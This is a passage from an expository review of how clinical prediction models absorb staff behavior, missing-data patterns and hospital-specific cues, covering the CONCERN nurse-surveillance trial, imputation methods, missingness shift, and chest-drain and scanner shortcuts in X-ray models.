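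In earlier tests on past records, CONCERN predicted deterioration about as well as the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS), a widely used score that adds up points for abnormal vital signs, but 42 hours sooner. This is probably the source of the "nearly two days" in *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, Columbia University Irving Medical Center's announcement of the trial results. The 42 hours do not represent a lead over the nurses, because CONCERN can detect deterioration only after they have changed their behavior.

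The trial lasted a year and covered 74 hospital units in two health systems. The researchers randomly assigned whole units, not individual patients, to use CONCERN or continue usual care, because doctors and nurses move between patients and could carry information from one group to the other. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 0.55% of patients in the CONCERN units died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the other units, a difference of four deaths per 1,000 admissions.

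Liu, in a summary for the medical digest JournalFeed, gives the total as 60,893 encounters and the adjusted reduction in the risk of death as 36%, with a 95% confidence interval of 22% to 47%. Hospital stays were 11% shorter. The risk of sepsis also fell, by 7.5% according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center. (Liu's hazard ratio of 0.96 implies only 4%, but the confidence interval beside it, 0.86 to 0.99, fits Columbia's figure better.)

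Unexpected transfers to intensive care rose by about 25%, although the protocol had listed them among the bad outcomes that CONCERN should reduce. Since deaths fell, the likelier explanation is that staff moved patients in time to help them. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (2026), a review of randomized trials, does not rank alarms on this outcome because a transfer may reflect either deterioration or an appropriate response to it. Hospitals without spare intensive care beds may not get the same benefit.

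A randomized trial showing fewer deaths is unusual in this field. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) reports that the evidence on whether AI sepsis alarms reduce deaths comes from non-randomized studies. One compared patients whose care teams confirmed an alert within three hours to patients whose teams did not. Teams may respond faster to obviously sick patients or on well-staffed shifts, so a difference in deaths may not be due to the alarm.

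But the CONCERN trial can't show how much of the benefit came from reading nurses' behavior. Staff in the CONCERN units were due to receive training and a new display along with the score, and the trial compared these units with usual care, not with a similar display driven by vital signs. The trial also covered only two health systems, in New York and Massachusetts, which is a narrow base for a method that depends on how nurses keep records. The protocol planned for 86 units, 12 more than the trial reported.

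*Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the signal in staff behavior. The study used 63,285 intensive care admissions from a database of 208 US hospitals to predict death or cardiac arrest 12 hours ahead. A model that used only how often staff recorded observations had an AUROC of 0.67, the same as MEWS. Combining the two raised the AUROC to 0.71, and 26% of the patients flagged by the combined model went on to deteriorate, compared with 12% for MEWS. Nurses' behavior therefore added predictive information that this simple vital-sign score missed.

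The test may have been easier than real use. For patients who survived, Wan and colleagues used observations from 36 to 12 hours before discharge, when many were presumably recovering and needed less watching. On a ward, the alarm would have to work without information about who will go home the next day.

### Who already knows what the alarm knows

Yang and colleagues give a mathematical result that helps explain how staff judgment can be a weakness in one alarm and the purpose of another. As before, V stands for the model's inputs other than traces of staff action, and W for the outcome. Let B be a clinician's existing judgment and S the model's output. Assume that, for patients with the same V, staff actions carry no information about the outcome beyond what is already in B. Then:

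I(W; S | V, B) = 0 and I(W; S | V) ≤ I(W; B | V)

The first part means that someone who knows both V and B learns nothing new about the outcome from the alarm. The second part means that someone who knows only V can learn at most the information in the judgment itself, which can be a lot. The doctor who ordered the antibiotic already knows B, but a physician who covers several wards and hasn't read the nurse's comments doesn't, and can learn some of it from CONCERN.

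The assumption won't always hold. A nurse's extra blood pressure readings may show a change the nurse hasn't noticed, in which case the software could add information the nurse didn't have. The CONCERN trial's result also doesn't depend on the alarm detecting anything the nurses had missed. The trial compared patient outcomes, so the lives saved would count even if the benefit came entirely from telling doctors what nurses already suspected.

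### Testing a model before recognition

In Yang and colleagues' framework, a hospital first decides which patients the model is for, what it should predict, how far ahead, and at what stage of care. If the hospital wants warnings before anyone suspects a problem, the developers have to find out where each important input comes from and whether it would exist that early. Before looking at the results, they choose a proxy for when staff recognized the problem. They then test the model only on predictions made before that point, and repeat the test with other plausible proxies.

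Every proxy has drawbacks:

| Recognition proxy | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion written in a note | Close to the moment of recognition | Staff write it late or inconsistently |
| Blood culture, lactate test or scan | Has a clear time | May be part of routine screening |
| Antibiotics or transfer to intensive care | Well defined | Usually follows a decision to act |
| Diagnosis code or complication grade | Easy to extract | May come days later |

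Routine orders can distort even the better proxies. In the Michigan study, 38% of lactate orders came from order sets, and some of those may not have reflected anyone's suspicion. The choice of proxy can also change the conclusion. The original Epic model's AUROC was 0.55 before the first treatment order but 0.49 before the first diagnostic order. A developer who reported only the first figure could claim that the model had a slight ability to warn doctors. Repeating the test makes such selective reporting harder.

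Lead times need the same care. Yang and colleagues split the usual figure into two parts:

time from alarm to event = time from alarm to proxy + time from proxy to event

For the patient whose doctor ordered antibiotics at 7:00, the alarm sounded at 7:20 and the sepsis criteria were met at 7:55. The alarm's 35-minute lead over the criteria is the order's 55-minute lead minus the 20 minutes between the order and the alarm. Yang and colleagues prove that a model can have a perfect AUROC and an arbitrarily long lead over the recorded event even when every alarm sounds after the proxy, which here is the antibiotic order.

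A developer may want to make the stronger claim that the model recognized a change in the patient before staff did. This requires an independent judgment of when the change became recognizable. Yang and colleagues propose that reviewers read the record as it stood at successive times, without knowing what happened next. For example, reviewers might see no sign of trouble at 6 am on the third day after pancreatic surgery, but agree at noon that the recovery is no longer normal. If staff order a scan at 5 pm, an alarm at 2 pm counts as recognition before that proxy. An alarm at 5 am would be a forecast, and one at 9 am would be impossible to classify because reviewers don't know when between 6 am and noon the change became recognizable.

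Yang and colleagues also recommend running the model silently, so that its alerts can't influence the orders used to judge it. They propose the framework but did not apply it to any data. The review step would take many hours of expert time, and reviewers may disagree. The simpler comparison with a recognition proxy needs only accurate timestamps, and both Epic studies show it is feasible.

### Why the fall in AUROC doesn't measure the shortcut

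Yang and colleagues warn against treating the fall in AUROC after applying the cutoff as the share of performance that came from staff suspicion, because the cutoff also changes which patients and moments the test includes. Patients whose illness staff recognized immediately may have no earlier predictions, so they drop out. Those who remain tend to have less obvious illness, and the proportion who develop the outcome changes. The cutoff also removes these patients' later hours, when the illness is usually more advanced and the record fuller, so their last included prediction is made longer before the outcome.

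Any of these changes can lower the AUROC of a model that doesn't use orders. Suppose an alarm uses only blood pressure, and doctors order cultures within minutes of a steep drop. Removing every prediction after the order also removes most of the steep drops, so the alarm will do worse on the remaining predictions even though it never used the orders. The AUROC of Kamran and colleagues' comparison model, which used no orders, fell by 0.09 under the same cutoff that was applied to the Epic model.

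A small fall doesn't prove that a model is unaffected by staff suspicion either, because a nurse may have begun taking more frequent readings an hour before anyone ordered a culture. An earlier proxy, if the record contains one, can help detect this. Comparing models on the same patients, over the same hours and with the same time to the outcome makes the fall easier to interpret, but the comparison model may still contain traces of staff behavior.

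*The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues, 2026) proves a more basic limit. When the decision to order a test depends on the quantity it measures, the records can't show how much of the predictive information comes from the result and how much from the order. For example, doctors order lactate partly because they expect it to be high, and nobody knows what the untested patients' values would have been. More records of the same kind wouldn't solve this, but measuring lactate in every patient would, because the order would no longer depend on anyone's suspicion.

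## Blank fields and default values

When nobody has measured a patient's lactate, developers have to fill the empty cell in the training table or drop the patient. Their choice matters because a missing value can be a clue to the patient's condition or care (informative missingness). Other cells are misleading because they look complete but hold a value that nobody measured.

### Why a field is blank

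A field is often blank because staff didn't think the measurement was necessary. *A giant with feet of clay* (2017) describes a deep learning model that treated a missing body mass index as a sign of lower cardiovascular risk. Many physicians apparently don't record the index for patients who seem healthy and aren't clearly overweight. Tan, Getzen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Informative missingness* that missing laboratory results may likewise reflect how worried clinicians were about the patient.

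A blank can also be a bad sign. Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026), in *Prediction with Missing Data*, give the example of an accident victim with a brain injury who can't tell staff about taking blood thinners. They also suggest that staff may skip an oxygen measurement when a patient looks stable, which would make that blank reassuring. But in their data on 678 trauma patients in Bordeaux, information on low blood oxygen was missing more often for the severely injured (33%) than for the others (14%).

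Other blanks reflect logistics. The patient may have had the test at another hospital, so the result is in a data source the model never receives. A laboratory may have run the test, but the result never reached the system. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (Gao, Albu and colleagues, 2025) reports that newborns at University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium had no electronic records before October 2013 because their department used paper. *Incompleteness of Electronic Health Records* attributes most gaps to processes involving patients, providers, technology and policy, rather than to technical limits alone.

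Laboratories also group tests into panels. In *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023) trained a model that predicted which intensive care patients had no sodium result, with an AUROC of 0.99. The strongest predictor was a missing bilirubin result. Bilirubin belongs to a large panel that always includes sodium, so a patient with a bilirubin result also has a sodium result. Hiding one blank from a model may therefore achieve little, because the model can infer it from the others.

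Statisticians classify blanks by what makes them more likely. Values are missing completely at random if every patient has the same chance of a blank, as when a machine breaks down. They are missing at random if the chance depends only on information in the record, such as the patient's ward. They are missing not at random if the chance also depends on something unrecorded, as when patients in severe pain decline to rate their pain. Developers can rarely tell from the data which of the last two applies, and one column can contain blanks of all three types.

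### Values that nobody measured

Software can fill a field before anyone has examined the patient. A form might open with "no" already selected under allergies, and a busy nurse might leave it there. Clinicians in the US Department of Veterans Affairs can choose a note template that inserts generic physical examination findings, according to *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*.

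*Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran et al., 2019) compared the notes of nine emergency physicians in training with what observers saw and heard during 180 patient encounters. The observers confirmed 53% of the body systems that the notes listed as examined and 39% of the symptom groups listed as discussed. The unconfirmed entries may have come from templates or habit, or from quick checks that the observers missed.

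Staff sometimes enter default values themselves. Jackson, Woods and colleagues (2023) analyzed 4.4 million sets of vital signs from four hospitals in Oxfordshire, England, in *The quality of vital signs measurements and value preferences*. Of all temperatures, 15.0% were exactly 36.0 °C, whereas a normal distribution fitted to the data predicts only about 4%. Jackson and colleagues estimate that staff wrongly entered 36.0 in 11.3% of cases. The thermometers gave an error message when a measurement failed, so they weren't responsible. More likely, staff sometimes typed a normal value because they had no working thermometer to hand or thought the patient looked well.

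A reading of 36.0 therefore contains some information about staff. The value made up 16.0% of readings after a normal temperature but only 5.7% after an abnormal one. Fevers take time to subside, which explains part of the difference, but the pattern remained after Jackson and colleagues allowed for this. The share of 36.0 readings also varied by place, from 11% at the orthopedic hospital to 22% at the district hospital. A model could learn to use 36.0 as a sign that nobody was worried, and checking for blanks would not reveal this because the field is filled in.

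Nurses often measure respiratory rate by counting breaths for 30 seconds and doubling the result, which always gives an even number. In Oxfordshire, 62% of the rates were even. In Kenyan children's wards, the figure was about 79%, according to *An observational study of monitoring of vital signs in children*.

These habits can change a patient's National Early Warning Score, a points system similar to MEWS. The scoring table in *Accuracy and interobserver-agreement of respiratory rate measurements by healthcare professionals* gives no points for 20 breaths a minute and two points for 21. A patient who takes 21 breaths a minute may be recorded at 20 or 22, and so get either no points or two. Temperatures from 36.1 to 38.0 °C get no points, but 36.0 gets one in the newer version of the score, so a nurse who enters 36.0 to mean "normal" makes the patient look slightly sicker.

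There is limited evidence that such entries change a trained model's predictions. Jackson and colleagues measured the habit but not its consequences, and Berdahl and colleagues compared notes with behavior. The best measurements of an effect on models involve database values that somebody entered in place of a blank.

Chen and colleagues found one in a dataset that researchers had long used to predict deaths from pneumonia. It had no heart rate for 91% of patients, apparently because staff recorded only abnormal ones, and it stored the missing rates as zero. No patient had a recorded rate between 38 and 125 beats a minute, a range that covers nearly all healthy people. Chen and colleagues trained an explainable boosting machine, a type of generalized additive model, so they could inspect its curve for heart rate. The curve was flat across the empty range between dangerously slow and dangerously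 fast rates. The model predicted about 30% higher odds of death for a patient with a normal recorded rate than for an otherwise identical patient with a rate of zero.

The model would still score well on held-out patients from the same dataset, because their normal heart rates are also recorded as zeros, but it would fail at a hospital that records every heart rate. Chen and colleagues report that earlier users of the data hadn't noticed the problem. Chen's team corrected it by editing the curve by hand to give normal heart rates the low risk that the model had assigned to zero.

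A formula can make the same substitution less visibly. The allostatic load index, a measure of the wear that stress causes, counts how many of ten measurements are unhealthy. A missing measurement adds nothing to the count, so the index treats it as healthy. A patient with three unhealthy results out of three scores the same as one with three out of ten. Weavil, Rigdon and Lotspeich (2026), in *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers*, used several versions of the index to predict hospital admission for 707 patients. Treating blanks as healthy, treating them as unhealthy and leaving them out gave similar performance on most measures. This suggests that a questionable default doesn't always do measurable harm, but the study was small and its models weren't very accurate.

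### What the model receives in place of a blank

Shahin and colleagues use four patients to show what happens when a database stores −1 for a lactate test that nobody ordered. The last two columns of this table add two other common treatments:

| Patient | Lactate ordered | Result (mmol/L) | With code −1 | With average filled in | With average and indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 and 0 |
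| B | Yes | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 and 0 |
| C | No | None | −1 | 2.65 | 2.65 and 1 |
| D | No | None | −1 | 2.65 | 2.65 and 1 |

The −1 is a sentinel value, a placeholder stored where no measurement was made. Lactate can't be negative, so a model can identify the untested patients perfectly with the rule "below zero". The column labeled lactate now holds both the test results and the doctors' decisions to order the test. If doctors order lactate mainly when they suspect sepsis, the column will help predict death even if the measured values add nothing. An analyst who sees that "lactate" is an important variable in the model could easily conclude that the blood chemistry matters, when the model is using only the order. (Separating the two is the problem for which Shahin and colleagues proved a limit.)

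The code chosen for a missing value also matters in a model that multiplies each value by a weight. Such a model treats −1 as a lactate slightly lower than patient B's, and 99 as an impossibly high one. A model built from decision trees can separate either code from real measurements with a single rule.

Imputation means filling in a blank with an estimate. The simplest estimate is the average of the known values, which for these four patients is (4.2 + 1.1)/2 = 2.65. Doctors usually regard a lactate above about 2 as raised, so this method gives an abnormal result to two patients who weren't tested because nobody saw a need for it. The average comes only from patients who had the test, and they tend to be sicker.

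Chen and colleagues found this error in an intensive care database. One variable, the P/F ratio, measures how well the lungs pass oxygen into the blood, and values near 1,000 indicate healthy lungs. Clinicians often skip the measurement if color returns quickly to a patient's fingertip after they press it. The ratio was missing for 60% of patients, and the average for the rest was 323.6, a fairly poor value. When Chen and colleagues filled in the missing values with this average, the model's risk curve dipped sharply at about 323 because the model had learned that nearly all patients with that exact value were healthy.

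The dip barely affected the model's overall accuracy, since its predictions for the 60% were right. But it is dangerous for the few patients whose measured ratio is about 323, because the model gives them a low risk too. Editing the curve can't correct this, as both groups are at the same point on it. Chen and colleagues recommend giving missing values a separate code such as −1, which at least keeps the measured and unmeasured patients apart.

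More sophisticated imputation methods estimate each missing value from the patient's other data. A random forest does this by combining many decision trees, and a nearest-neighbor method does it by averaging the values of similar patients. Both filled in P/F ratios well below 1,000, although the true values were probably close to 1,000. This lowered the model's risk estimates for patients with ratios from 0 to 800. Chen and colleagues consider this potentially worse than the dip at 323 because it affects more patients and is harder to see.

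A missing-value indicator is an extra column that holds 1 if the value is missing and 0 if it isn't. In a model that adds up weighted variables, lactate then contributes:

contribution = w × (stored lactate) + c × (indicator)

If blanks are filled with 2.65, an untested patient's score includes 2.65w + c, where w is the weight on the test value and c is the weight on the missing-value indicator. If they are filled with 99 instead, the score includes 99w + c, and training will fit a different c to compensate. The filled-in number no longer matters, so w can reflect the measured values alone. The indicator makes the model's use of the blank explicit, but the model still learns from the doctor's decision not to order the test.

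Recurrent neural networks, which read a record step by step, can use the timing of gaps as well. For each variable and hour, the network can receive the latest value, an indicator of whether staff measured it that hour, and the time since the last measurement. A well-known design called GRU-D also lets old values fade:

value used = g × last value + (1 − g) × average

Here g is close to 1 just after a measurement and falls toward 0 over time, at a rate the network learns. If patient A has no new lactate result for some hours and g has fallen to 0.5, the network uses 0.5 × 4.2 + 0.5 × 2.65, or about 3.4.

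Sun and colleagues (2024) compared ways of handling missing laboratory results in 105,198 patient encounters. Recurrent networks generally predicted best when their input also marked which results were missing, either as a category or as a learned set of numbers. Some of their advantage may come from processing results in order, which simpler models don't do.

### Predicting bloodstream infections

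Gao and colleagues compared these approaches, apart from recurrent networks, on predicting bloodstream infections in patients with a central line, a catheter in a large vein that can let bacteria into the blood. The data covered 30,862 periods during which patients at the Leuven hospitals had such a catheter in 2012 and 2013, and 970 of these periods led to a bloodstream infection. Each day, a model used 21 variables to estimate the patient's risk of infection over the next seven days. Many of the variables had large gaps. For example, creatinine values were missing in 87% of the catheter periods.

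The researchers repeatedly trained the model on two-thirds of the admissions and tested it on the rest, 100 times in all. The AUROC varied with the number of days since the catheter went in, and these are the highest daily averages:

| Treatment of missing values | Highest mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Fixed value (99) with indicators | 0.782 |
| Median or most common value | 0.776 |
| Estimate from a regression model | 0.768 |
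| Estimate from a patient's earlier values, with indicators | 0.783 |

The indicator method also did best on a measure of overall accuracy and took the least time to prepare the data. Multiple imputation, which fills in each gap several times with different plausible values and pools the predictions, did no better than the indicators. Adding indicators to the other methods generally improved them, but the combinations did almost no better than indicators alone.

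The differences are small. An AUROC of 0.782 instead of 0.776 means ordering about six more pairs per 1,000 correctly. The evaluation also favored indicators, because the training and test patients came from the same hospital in the same two years, so the reasons for blanks were the same in both groups. Gao and colleagues note that after 2017, doctors at Leuven rarely ordered blood tests for ciclosporin, a drug that suppresses the immune system. The model includes that blood test, so a blank in its column would mean something different today.

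### When the reasons for blanks change

A missingness shift is a change between training and use in why values are missing, such as the switch to universal lactate testing in the first invented example. Suppose a hospital tests lactate in 200 of its 1,000 patients, and 40 of the tested patients and 16 of the 800 untested patients die. A model that uses only the indicator of whether lactate was tested learns a risk of 40/200 = 20% for tested patients and 16/800 = 2% for untested ones. It predicts 40 + 16 = 56 deaths, which is correct, and its AUROC is 0.77.

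The hospital then decides to test everyone. If the patients are as sick as before and the extra tests don't change their treatment, 56 of the next 1,000 will die. But the model predicts 200 deaths, because it gives every tested patient a risk of 20%. Its AUROC falls to 0.50 because everyone has the same score. If the hospital instead ran out of test kits, the model would predict 20 deaths.

Giving the model the lactate values helps but doesn't remove the problem. Suppose that 100 of the original 200 tests were normal and that 10 of those patients died. The model learns that a normal result means a 10% risk, because its training data includes normal results only from patients who worried a doctor. If all 800 newly tested patients have normal results, the model predicts 80 deaths, but only 16 of them die.

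Small administrative changes could have a similar effect. Gao and colleagues imagine a hospital that starts requiring nurses to tick a box for each routine check. A missing entry might previously have meant that the nurse found nothing wrong, but after the change every patient has an entry. Catoire and colleagues warn that developers can also cause a shift if they fill gaps in the training data with measurements that won't be available when the model is in use.

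*Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* (2020) uses synthetic data to show how a model's performance may suffer once people know which variables are predictive. For example, a doctor who learns that lactate predicts death has a reason to order the test more often, which would change what a missing value indicates.

### Whether a prediction should use the blanks at all

Catoire and colleagues argue that developers should settle this question before they choose a method, because two different probabilities are at stake. One uses only the known values:

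P(outcome | known values)

The other also uses the pattern of which values are known:

P(outcome | known values, pattern of blanks)

An accident victim who can't report taking blood thinners may leave that field blank in the record. The patient's risk of brain injury is then higher than the other fields alone would indicate, because being unable to answer can be a sign of brain injury.

Using the pattern of blank fields adds information, so it can't make the best possible prediction worse. A prediction that uses the pattern is also easier to learn. Every patient in the training data has a pattern, so with enough data a developer can estimate the risk for each one directly, whatever the reasons for the blanks. Catoire and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with two variables, where methods that used the pattern came close to the lowest possible error in all five scenarios.

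The argument against using the missingness indicator is that the pattern of blank fields may change after training, which is called a missingness shift. The worked example illustrates the trade-off using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with death counted as 1 and survival as 0. Lower scores are better. A model that ignores the indicator and has no other inputs predicts the average risk of 5.6% for every patient.

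| Model | Deaths predicted, 200 tested | Brier score | Deaths predicted, all tested | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the indicator | 56 | 0.048 | 200 | 0.074 |
| Ignores the indicator | 56 | 0.053 | 56 | 0.053 |

Using the indicator improves the score by 0.005 while the hospital's habits stay the same and worsens it by 0.021 once they change. Real changes are usually less complete than this one, and Catoire and colleagues did not measure the effect of any real change.

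Ignoring the pattern of blanks is also difficult. If a developer leaves out the indicator but fills every blank with 323.6, that value still marks the blanks, as the dip in the risk curve showed. To estimate the risk for a lactate of 4.2 regardless of whether anyone ordered the test, the developer would need to know which untested patients had a lactate of 4.2. Multiple imputation can substitute well for that knowledge if the blanks depend only on recorded information. In the simulations, it failed to estimate either target correctly when the blanks depended on the missing value itself.

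Results from real patients are inconclusive. In Bordeaux, Catoire and colleagues predicted severe injury with a separate model for each pattern of blanks, which gave a Brier score of 0.165 (lower is better). Multiple imputation scored 0.228 without indicators and 0.299 with them. Since 21.7% of the patients had severe injuries, giving everyone that average risk would have scored 0.170. The separate models did only slightly better than this, and the other two did worse. Catoire and colleagues suspect that their model with indicators was too simple because it didn't let a blank change the meaning of the other variables.

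Separate models also need many patients per pattern. Weavil and colleagues had 16 patterns among their 707 patients, and some patterns included only one person. Separate models appeared to predict hospital admission better when tested on the patients used for training, but the advantage disappeared on held-out patients.

The pattern seems worth using at a hospital that has plenty of data, stable testing rules and the means to retrain its model when those rules change. A developer who plans to sell one model to many hospitals has more reason to avoid using it. In either case, monitoring the share of blanks in each column is an easy precaution. In the lactate example, that share falls from 80% to zero as soon as the new policy begins, well before anyone could notice that the predicted deaths aren't happening.

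## X-ray models that recognized the hospital, and what comparing hospitals can prove

X-rays have no blank fields for a developer to monitor, but they differ by scanner, by department and by what doctors have already done to the patient. Studies from 2018 and 2019 found that image models can detect these differences and use them to predict disease. These studies are still the best-known evidence that models learn hospital routines as well as signs of disease.

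### Recognizing the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on chest X-rays from two US hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and Mount Sinai in New York. They tested it on new X-rays from those systems and a third in Indiana.

| Test X-rays | AUROC |
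|---|---|
| NIH and Mount Sinai combined | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The combined score is higher than either hospital's own score, although it covers the same X-rays, because 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1% of NIH's. Many comparisons in the combined test pair a Mount Sinai patient who has pneumonia with an NIH patient who doesn't, and a model can order those pairs correctly just by recognizing the hospital. Zech and colleagues found that ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861.

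A second network correctly identified the hospital system for 99.95% of NIH X-rays and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture to mark left or right, but most regions of an NIH X-ray were enough by themselves to identify the hospital system.

Record-keeping contributed to the difference in pneumonia rates. Software took the labels from radiologists' reports, and at Mount Sinai it labeled a case as pneumonia even if the radiologist had only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Most Mount Sinai X-rays also came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department.

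To check that the hospital cue was responsible, the researchers built groups of 10,000 patients from each hospital that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the AUROC was 0.739 on new patients from the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUROC rose to 0.899 at the original hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The uneven split made the model look much better and probably made it worse. (Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so its figures are imprecise.)

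Training at a single hospital doesn't avoid the problem. A network could tell Mount Sinai's emergency department from its inpatient wards without error, because the two used portable scanners from different manufacturers. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% versus 33%), so the type of scanner helped predict the disease.

### Hip fractures and scanners

*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) measured how well a model performs when such clues stop being informative. The study used about 23,600 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, 3% of which showed a fracture according to the radiologists' reports. From the image alone, the models identified the scanner perfectly (AUROC 1.00) and often correctly predicted whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority (0.79). The AUROC for fractures was 0.78.

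For the retest, they kept the 207 test X-rays with a fracture and varied the X-rays without one that they compared them to.

| How the X-rays without a fracture were chosen | AUROC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also matched on body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also matched on hospital variables such as scanner, department and order priority | 0.52 |

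With full matching, the model did no better than guessing (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). Matching only on age and sex would not have revealed the problem. The hospital variables alone predicted fractures with an AUROC of 0.89, and adding the image didn't improve this.

This is mainly a warning about weak models. The researchers shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels and summarized it in ten numbers, which may have erased fine fracture lines, and their training data included only 572 X-rays with a fracture. When they applied the same kind of matching to an Australian hip-fracture model by Gale and colleagues, its AUROC stayed at 0.99. That model first located the hip joint, then analyzed it at much higher resolution. It was also trained on twice as many images, 12% of which showed a fracture. The Australian data had fewer variables to match on, so the test was less strict, but the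 result suggests that a model relies less on cues about the scanner when it can detect the fracture itself.

Hidden cues can also mislead a radiologist who uses the model. If the image score already reflects the patient's age or a recent fall, a radiologist who adds those facts counts them twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image score with patient data as if the two were independent. This combination had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together.

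### The drain that stood in for the disease

Some cues are common to nearly all hospitals. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) with a chest drain, a tube clearly visible on X-rays. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues examined a network trained on the NIH X-rays. A radiologist reviewed its errors and found that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed were in patients without a drain, even though 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had one.

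Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, repeated the comparison with networks trained on CheXpert, a collection of X-rays from Stanford. The table gives the AUROC for each study.

| Collapsed lungs in the test | Trained and tested on NIH | Trained and tested on Stanford | Trained on Stanford, tested on NIH |
|---|---|---|---|
| With and without drains | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
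| With drains only | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Without drains only | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.66 |

The networks did worst on patients without a drain, who need detection most because nobody has treated them yet. Zech and colleagues had warned that such a model might wrongly clear emergency patients because they lacked a drain.

The drain may not explain the whole gap. Doctors tend to drain larger collapses, for example, which are easier to see. A more direct test uses patients who have a collapsed lung but no drain, or a drain but no collapsed lung. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained a network on Stanford X-rays selected so that most patients with a collapsed lung had a drain and most others didn't. Its AUROC was 0.995 on new patients who fitted this pattern and 0.23 on patients who didn't. The size of the collapse can't explain a score this far below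 0.5.

Drains can also create apparent differences in accuracy between groups of patients. Earlier work had found that networks detected collapsed lungs less accurately in one sex than in the other. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that men and women had drains at different rates, and that the accuracy gap was no longer statistically significant once the researchers balanced the data by drains.

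### Removing the cue

The most direct remedy is to erase the cue from the training images. Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, tested this with the text and measurement marks that staff add to ultrasound images during pregnancy scans. They trained a network to outline organs in images that included the marks, then ran it on videos in which staff froze the picture and annotated it. The outlines shifted as the marks appeared, although the picture underneath hadn't changed. For the fetal head, the outlines before and after annotation had an overlap score of 89 out of 100. The overlap was 98 for a network trained on images without the marks.

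A cue such as a tube lying across the lung is harder to erase. Another option is to rebalance the training data so that exceptions to the pattern appear as often as examples of it. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared this with more elaborate methods on Stanford X-rays. The task was to detect fluid around the lungs. The shortcut was the patient's sex, which allows a similar test even though it is not a trace of hospital routine. They selected training data in which sex matched the diagnosis in 95% of cases, then reversed the pattern for testing.

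| Training method | AUROC with the pattern reversed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.46 |
| Penalizing the network if its features reveal the patient's sex | 0.64 |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 |
| Best methods that separate features of disease from features of sex | 0.85 |

Simple rebalancing did almost as well as the best method, but it requires knowing the cue in advance and having some exceptions to copy. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses a harder version of the drain problem, in which all 576 training patients with a collapsed lung have a drain and none of the other 576 do. It also leaves finding the shortcut to an AI agent rather than the researchers.

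Kina and Petersen leave the network unchanged and correct its scores. In their training data, a collapsed lung is much more common among patients with drains, so the network learns to give them higher scores. The correction estimates what each score would be if the disease were equally common in both groups:

corrected odds = original odds × [π*/(1 − π*)] ÷ [π/(1 − π)]

Here π is the share of the patient's group who have the disease, and π* is a reference share used for everyone. Suppose that 75% of patients with a drain and 25% of those without one have a collapsed lung, and that π* is 50%. A score of 0.75 for a patient with a drain drops to 0.50, while a score of 0.50 for a patient without one rises to 0.75.

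This kind of correction, fitted to separate validation data, raised the AUROC on the contradictory patients from 0.23 to 0.73. The network must therefore have learned something about the lung itself, even though the drain dominated its scores. However, the correction also lowered the AUROC for patients who matched the pattern from 0.995 to 0.73, and the test set had only 100 X-rays.

The correction requires a person or a program to report whether each new patient has a drain, and this step is easy to automate. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes a drain detector that took 30 minutes to train on one graphics card and found every drain in its test set, with an overall accuracy of 97.1%. The detector's short training time and high accuracy also show how easily a network can learn the shortcut.

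Changing the network's design is less promising. Kina and Petersen found that classifiers built on large pretrained image models relied on drains in the same way, although they did better overall. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites tests on four chest X-ray collections in which no design was consistently robust to a change of collection.

Some cues are also invisible to people. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) present a way to look for these in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*. They rank the regions of an image by their importance to a diagnostic model, then do the same for a model trained to predict a suspected cue, such as sex. Similar rankings suggest a shortcut, but someone still has to suspect the cue and have labels for it. The researchers also caution that gains from training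 methods meant to discourage shortcuts don't necessarily last when the data really change.

### Keeping what holds at several hospitals

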